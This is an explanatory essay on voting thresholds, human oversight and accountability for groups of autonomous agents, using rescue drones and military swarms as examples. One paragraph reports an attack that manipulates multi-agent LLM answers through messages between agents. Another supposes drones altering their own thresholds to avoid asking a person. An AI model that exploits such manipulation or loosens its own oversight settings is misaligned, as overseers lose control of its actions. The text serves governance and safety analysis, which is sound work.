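A threshold is correct only for the detectors, group size and conditions used to calculate it. Suppose an update raises the share of occupied spots where each drone votes yes from 80% to 90%, and the share of empty ones from 25% to 40%. Six yes votes would then mean a 71% chance that someone is there, down from 97%. Drones that keep the old threshold would waste 17 rafts per 1,000 spots without asking a person, up from one. An engineer who looks mainly at missed people would still see an improvement.

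The coordinator could see this change in their workload, because the share of spots with four or five votes rises from 10% to 26%. Over 200 spots, the original drones should send between about 12 and 29 requests, while the updated ones would send about 52. A count above or below the expected range is a reason to stop and test the drones, since overconfident detectors can also reduce the number of requests.

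Connecting agents to one another can invalidate a threshold even if no agent changes. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines systems whose designers calibrate models that answer alone, then let them read other agents' answers. The questions stay the same but the models' responses shift, so the calibration guarantee no longer holds. When an attacker used this shift to change answers, the act-or-ask rule from *From Debate to Decision* still acted on the attacker's answer in 12% of the changed cases, compared with 71% for the largest single model in the test. Designers therefore have to calibrate the group as it will operate, including any messages between agents.

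### Who may change a threshold

The bounds depend on two kinds of input, and different people should control each. The people who run the flood response decide how bad it is to waste a raft, miss a person or interrupt someone. Engineers measure the error rates and estimate the prior. Software can then calculate the bounds. Shaikh recommends the same separation because, when those judgments change, the bounds can be recalculated without new test data.

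The people in charge may find it easier to state how many wrong actions they will accept. In a follow-up to their work on debates, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, turn this limit into a threshold before the system goes into use. If the user accepts wrong actions in 10% of all cases, the method reserves three percentage points for calibration data that are unrepresentative by chance and two for information lost in summarising the debate. The remaining five points set the threshold, so the system acts only if a cautious estimate of its chance of being right is at least 95%. If one of the method's assumptions might fail, the probability of that failure is added to the 10%.

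The system used only 9% to 12% of its budget on the benchmarks where it acted more than rarely. The researchers had chosen budgets that kept use below 10% on the training data, so the low use is partly by design. Thresholds tuned separately for each task could do about as well, but a declared budget lets anyone later compare the actual error rate with the one the user accepted.

A sensible rule lets the coordinator respond to events during the search by widening the ask band at once, provided the coordinator can keep up, since this only brings more decisions to a person. A second person should have to approve any change that lets the drones act alone on fewer votes or fly on without asking at higher tallies. Both kinds of change should expire at the end of the flight unless someone renews them. The drones should not be able to change the thresholds, the costs or the prior, because any of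 these would let them narrow the band.

This works if one organisation controls all seven drones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that organisations lose unilateral control once their agents share an environment. If a fire brigade owns four of the drones and a charity owns three, they have to agree before the flight on who may change the rule for the whole group.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* recommends recording approvals, rejections and the reasons for them. A change of threshold needs a record of its own, with:

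- the old and new bounds, and the costs, prior and error rates behind them
- the software version, the group size and the tests that produced the error rates
- who requested the change, who approved it and why
- the expected share of requests and the expected rates of both errors
- when the change takes effect, when it expires, and what would lead to an earlier review

Each version of the rule should have a number, which the carrier logs with every decision. A new version should take effect only between spots, after every drone has confirmed it. Otherwise, five votes may lead one drone to ask the coordinator under the new rule while the carrier drops the raft under the old one.

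## Who answers for a decision that no single machine made

Suppose the drones drop their raft on empty water, and somebody later drowns nearby because they have no raft left. Investigators would need more than one drone's record to determine who made the mistake. If exactly four drones voted yes under majority rule, each was pivotal, because a single no would have kept the raft on board. If five or more voted yes, none was pivotal. No drone is pivotal in 18% of wrong drops when the drones' errors are independent, and in about two thirds when the errors have a latent correlation of 0.6. Shared errors therefore make it harder to trace a wrong drop to one drone, although they may point to something all the drones share, such as the detector.

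The drones may also have dropped the raft without malfunctioning. Whoever chose a threshold of four accepted that the drones would waste the raft at about 7% of empty spots, so if the drones performed as tested, those people have to answer for the drop. But if the true rate was 21% because nobody had measured how often the drones err together, the inquiry should turn to the people who tested the drones.

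Most writing on responsibility for group decisions by machines concerns military swarms. The law of armed conflict doesn't govern a flood rescue, but finding the responsible person is difficult in much the same way.

### Three ways to place the human decision

Burak Oktenli argues in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) that choosing how a swarm combines its members' readings is a legal decision as well as an engineering one. The institute belongs to the US Military Academy at West Point, but the article is his own analysis and has no official standing.

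A commander who uses a swarm has the same legal duties as one who orders artillery fire. The commander must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions to spare civilians. Oktenli argues that responsibility under this law depends on a human decision with foreseeable results. He cites four difficulties that Vincent Boulanin identified in 2022: the law is unsettled, software can be unpredictable, many people contribute to the system, and a commander may be unable to foresee what it will do. In Oktenli's view, only the last is even partly an engineering problem.

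He then describes three patterns, which differ in where they leave the human decision.

| How the group works | Where the human decision lies | What an inquiry would face |
|---|---|---|
| The group acts only when each member's own threshold is met | In explicit confirmations for individual members | A fairly clear chain of recorded decisions |
| The operation succeeds if enough members reach their goals | Spread across the whole operation | No member's conduct shows whether the operation was lawful |
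| One leader coordinates and the others follow | With the person who set the leader's parameters | Whether that person understood what the followers would do |

Oktenli finds examples of each pattern in the war in Ukraine, but he relies on other analysts' accounts of how forces operate, and those accounts contain little about the software. The pattern with individual thresholds is easy to trace only because people confirm each step. If seven drones checked their own thresholds with no person involved, the log would contain seven machine confirmations and no human decision.

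The vote on the raft doesn't quite fit any of Oktenli's three patterns. In the second, "enough members" describes how an operation succeeds, whereas in a k-of-n rule it determines when the group acts. A vote is easier to investigate in one respect, because it triggers the action at a definite moment and the carrier can record the tally. But even a complete tally won't help an inquiry find what Oktenli calls "a human decision that the architecture never required".

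Using many drones doesn't create this problem by itself. Oktenli notes that Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases in June 2025 used roughly 100 drones, reportedly with one pilot for each. Verbruggen suggests the term "proto-swarms" for attacks by many machines that don't coordinate with one another.

### Reviewing the rule before anyone uses it

Oktenli wants lawyers to examine the combination rule during the weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article already requires the treaty's parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Under Oktenli's proposal, the reviewer would have to state, before the swarm first flies, where a person's judgement enters in each mode of operation.

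Verbruggen gives a practical reason to start early. Defence projects take up so much money, time and prestige that they rarely change when someone raises a problem at the end.

A change of threshold should lead to a new review, just as a new detector would. Lowering the raft threshold from four votes to three raises the share of empty spots where a raft is wrongly dropped from 7% to 24%. Nothing in an individual drone changes, so a reviewer who examined only the drones would miss the difference.

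Oktenli says that engineers and commanders fix the rule at design time, but they can leave some of its settings open until a mission begins. Verbruggen compares two air defence systems that differ in this way. Commanders write a doctrine for each Aegis mission that limits how the system may be used, while Patriot operators choose among modes that others programmed earlier. She reports an argument that Aegis reflects the intent of the mission commander and Patriot reflects the intent of its designers and testers. Similarly, if the coordinator sets the raft threshold before each flight, the coordinator has made a decision that an inquiry can examine. If the manufacturer fixes it at four, the decision was made by people who may know nothing about this flood.

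Oktenli also considers unalterable records necessary but insufficient. A log needs the votes and settings for any reconstruction, but he would have investigators also check the data behind them. An adversary could distort the swarm's picture of its surroundings over several weeks, and the logs would still agree with one another. In the raft example, seven consistent logs would help little if all the drones had received the same false map.

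### Controlling the group instead of its members

Verbruggen's study uses the same four command structures as Scharre's *Commanding the Swarm*, but it examines how much influence each leaves to people, whereas Scharre is mainly concerned with which structure suits a task.

Scharre suggests that a swarm could use different structures for different decisions, and could switch to decentralised decisions when it loses bandwidth. He also suggests dividing the work between people, so that one monitors the machines, another sets goals and a third approves high-risk actions. An inquiry would then have a named person for each task. But switching structures makes responsibility harder to trace, because a drop that needed approval at noon might need only four votes after the radio fails. The inquiry would also have to find out who authorised the switch.

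*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes three concepts that are often all called "control". *Command* concerns the orders that people give, *control* concerns how algorithms distribute tasks within the swarm, and *coordination* concerns how the machines carry out those tasks together. Voting is a method of coordination. The coordinator's order to search the flooded area is command, while the machines carry out the count that releases the raft among themselves, under a rule that people wrote.

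Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that steering each robot in a swarm is impossible and counterproductive, so human involvement has to shift to the swarm as a whole. They found no general method for explaining how rules for individuals produce the behaviour of a group, but they reject the idea that swarming inevitably removes human control. Simple voting rules support their view, because a designer who understands the members' errors well can calculate the group's error rates. The calculation is much less reliable when members respond to one another.

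Verbruggen defines human control as the extent of people's influence on the outcome of a mission. This is a stricter test than whether a person gave final approval, because someone can approve an action without understanding the situation. She also includes unarmed swarms, since information from a reconnaissance swarm can lead to a deadly attack. The designers and users of a group that only votes on what it has detected may therefore bear some of the responsibility for what happens.

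Older systems provide evidence for this concern. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) reviews air defence systems, which at least 89 states operate. People still authorise or supervise the use of force, but automation has often made them passive supervisors with only a few seconds to react. Problems in how people and machines interacted contributed to the shooting down of civilian aircraft. Bode argues that such practices gradually lower what states accept as adequate human control, whatever those states promise in their declarations. Before an inquiry blames the person who consented to a drop or failed to veto it, it should establish what that person could see and how long they had.

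### The case for limits set in advance

Requiring human approval at every step also has drawbacks. Scharre and Verbruggen both point out that decentralised swarms need less contact with an operator. If the flood knocks out the radio link, seven drones that can decide together may still save someone, whereas drones that need the coordinator's consent can't.

People can exercise control before the machines start. Scharre compares this to a commander who states an intent and leaves subordinates to carry it out. For the raft, the coordinator could restrict drops to the flooded area, end the authority to drop at dusk and require four votes. These limits would still apply without a radio link. The Turkish delegation took a similar position at the UN talks in September 2026. According to a UN transcript, it said references to human control and judgement should not be read as requiring "constant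 direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

Limits of this kind make a person answerable for the range of possible outcomes, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular decision is right. A group with one raft can waste only one, but if four spots in five are empty and the drones' errors are independent, about 23% of its drops will still be wrong. If the errors have a latent correlation of 0.6, about half will be. A cap on the number of actions is therefore strong protection only when each mistake is tolerable.

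Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, describes the same tension in US military thinking, between benefiting from a swarm's self-organisation and keeping it from becoming dangerous. He concludes that swarming requires a new approach to legal regulation. Oktenli disagrees, arguing that existing law is adequate if lawyers apply it when engineers choose the combination rule. Oktenli has the better case for a simple vote, because the rule can be inspected. But when a group's members keep influencing one another, it is harder to see how a reviewer could foresee the group's actions, even with all of its code.

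### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Swarms have been a small part of these talks. In a 2016 summary, the chair said it would be unclear how people could maintain meaningful control over swarms. But Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found that the debate had focused on one operator with one weapon or a few.

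An expert group produced the most detailed drafts. Its provisional *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as "one or more weapons" joined with other technology into a working unit that can find, choose and attack a target by itself. This wording could cover a whole swarm that acts as one. The text doesn't mention swarms or voting, though several of its provisions would affect them:

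- States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a person, which would presumably stop a group from lowering its own threshold.
- States should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets or what effects it is likely to have.
- Responsibility stays with states and people, and nobody can transfer it to a machine.

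The effect of the limit on engagements depends on what counts as one system. A limit of one allows seven drones a single action between them if they form one system, but seven actions if each drone is a separate system. The draft also requires a responsible chain of command but doesn't specify which person in it answers for a combined vote.

A later draft, from July 2026, added requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A record from each machine would not be enough to make a voting group's decision traceable and explainable, because the decision depends on how the votes are combined. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), welcomed the requirements but objected that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people.

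The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The treaty's review conference did not start those negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the states agreed on 21 November 2026 that the experts would work on an "international instrument" during 2027 and 2028. They postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law governs the technology. By one campaign group's count, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the conference made decisions by consensus, which gives every state a veto.

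Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened on the final night of talks. "Negotiate" became "elaborate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed. Løvold considers the result non-committal, while the Swiss ambassador who presided called it a significant step forward. No treaty currently exists specifically for autonomous weapons, so a military swarm that votes is subject to the general law of armed conflict and its own government's requirements.

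### American and European rules

In the United States, the main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though they don't always have to approve each action. Autonomous weapons must also stay within limits of time and place that match the intentions of commanders and operators. If they can't, they must stop or seek further human input. Such limits could apply to a swarm, but the directive sets its standard for a weapon system and has no rule for combining several machines' votes. As a department policy, it is easier to change than a law. A separate, nonbinding US political declaration from 2023, which Bode cites, asks senior officials to oversee military AI appropriately.

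The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively during use. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the article also bars anyone from acting on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

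This is a k-of-n rule written into law, but the voters are people checking the output of one system. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and correctly confirms 95% of true ones. If their errors are independent, both people will confirm 1% of false matches and about 90% of true ones. The word "separately" matters because two people who discuss the case first, or who both trust the machine, may make the same mistake.

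The original Act would have applied Article 14 to these systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council supported 2 December 2027 as the new date.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, so it might cover some rescue drones. If one supplier sold all seven drones as a package, a regulator could reasonably treat the group as one system and require a way to stop it as a whole. This is less clear if a fire brigade and a charity connect drones from different suppliers. Even if each drone had adequate oversight of its own, Article 14 would not specify which of the two organisations has to answer for the threshold of four.
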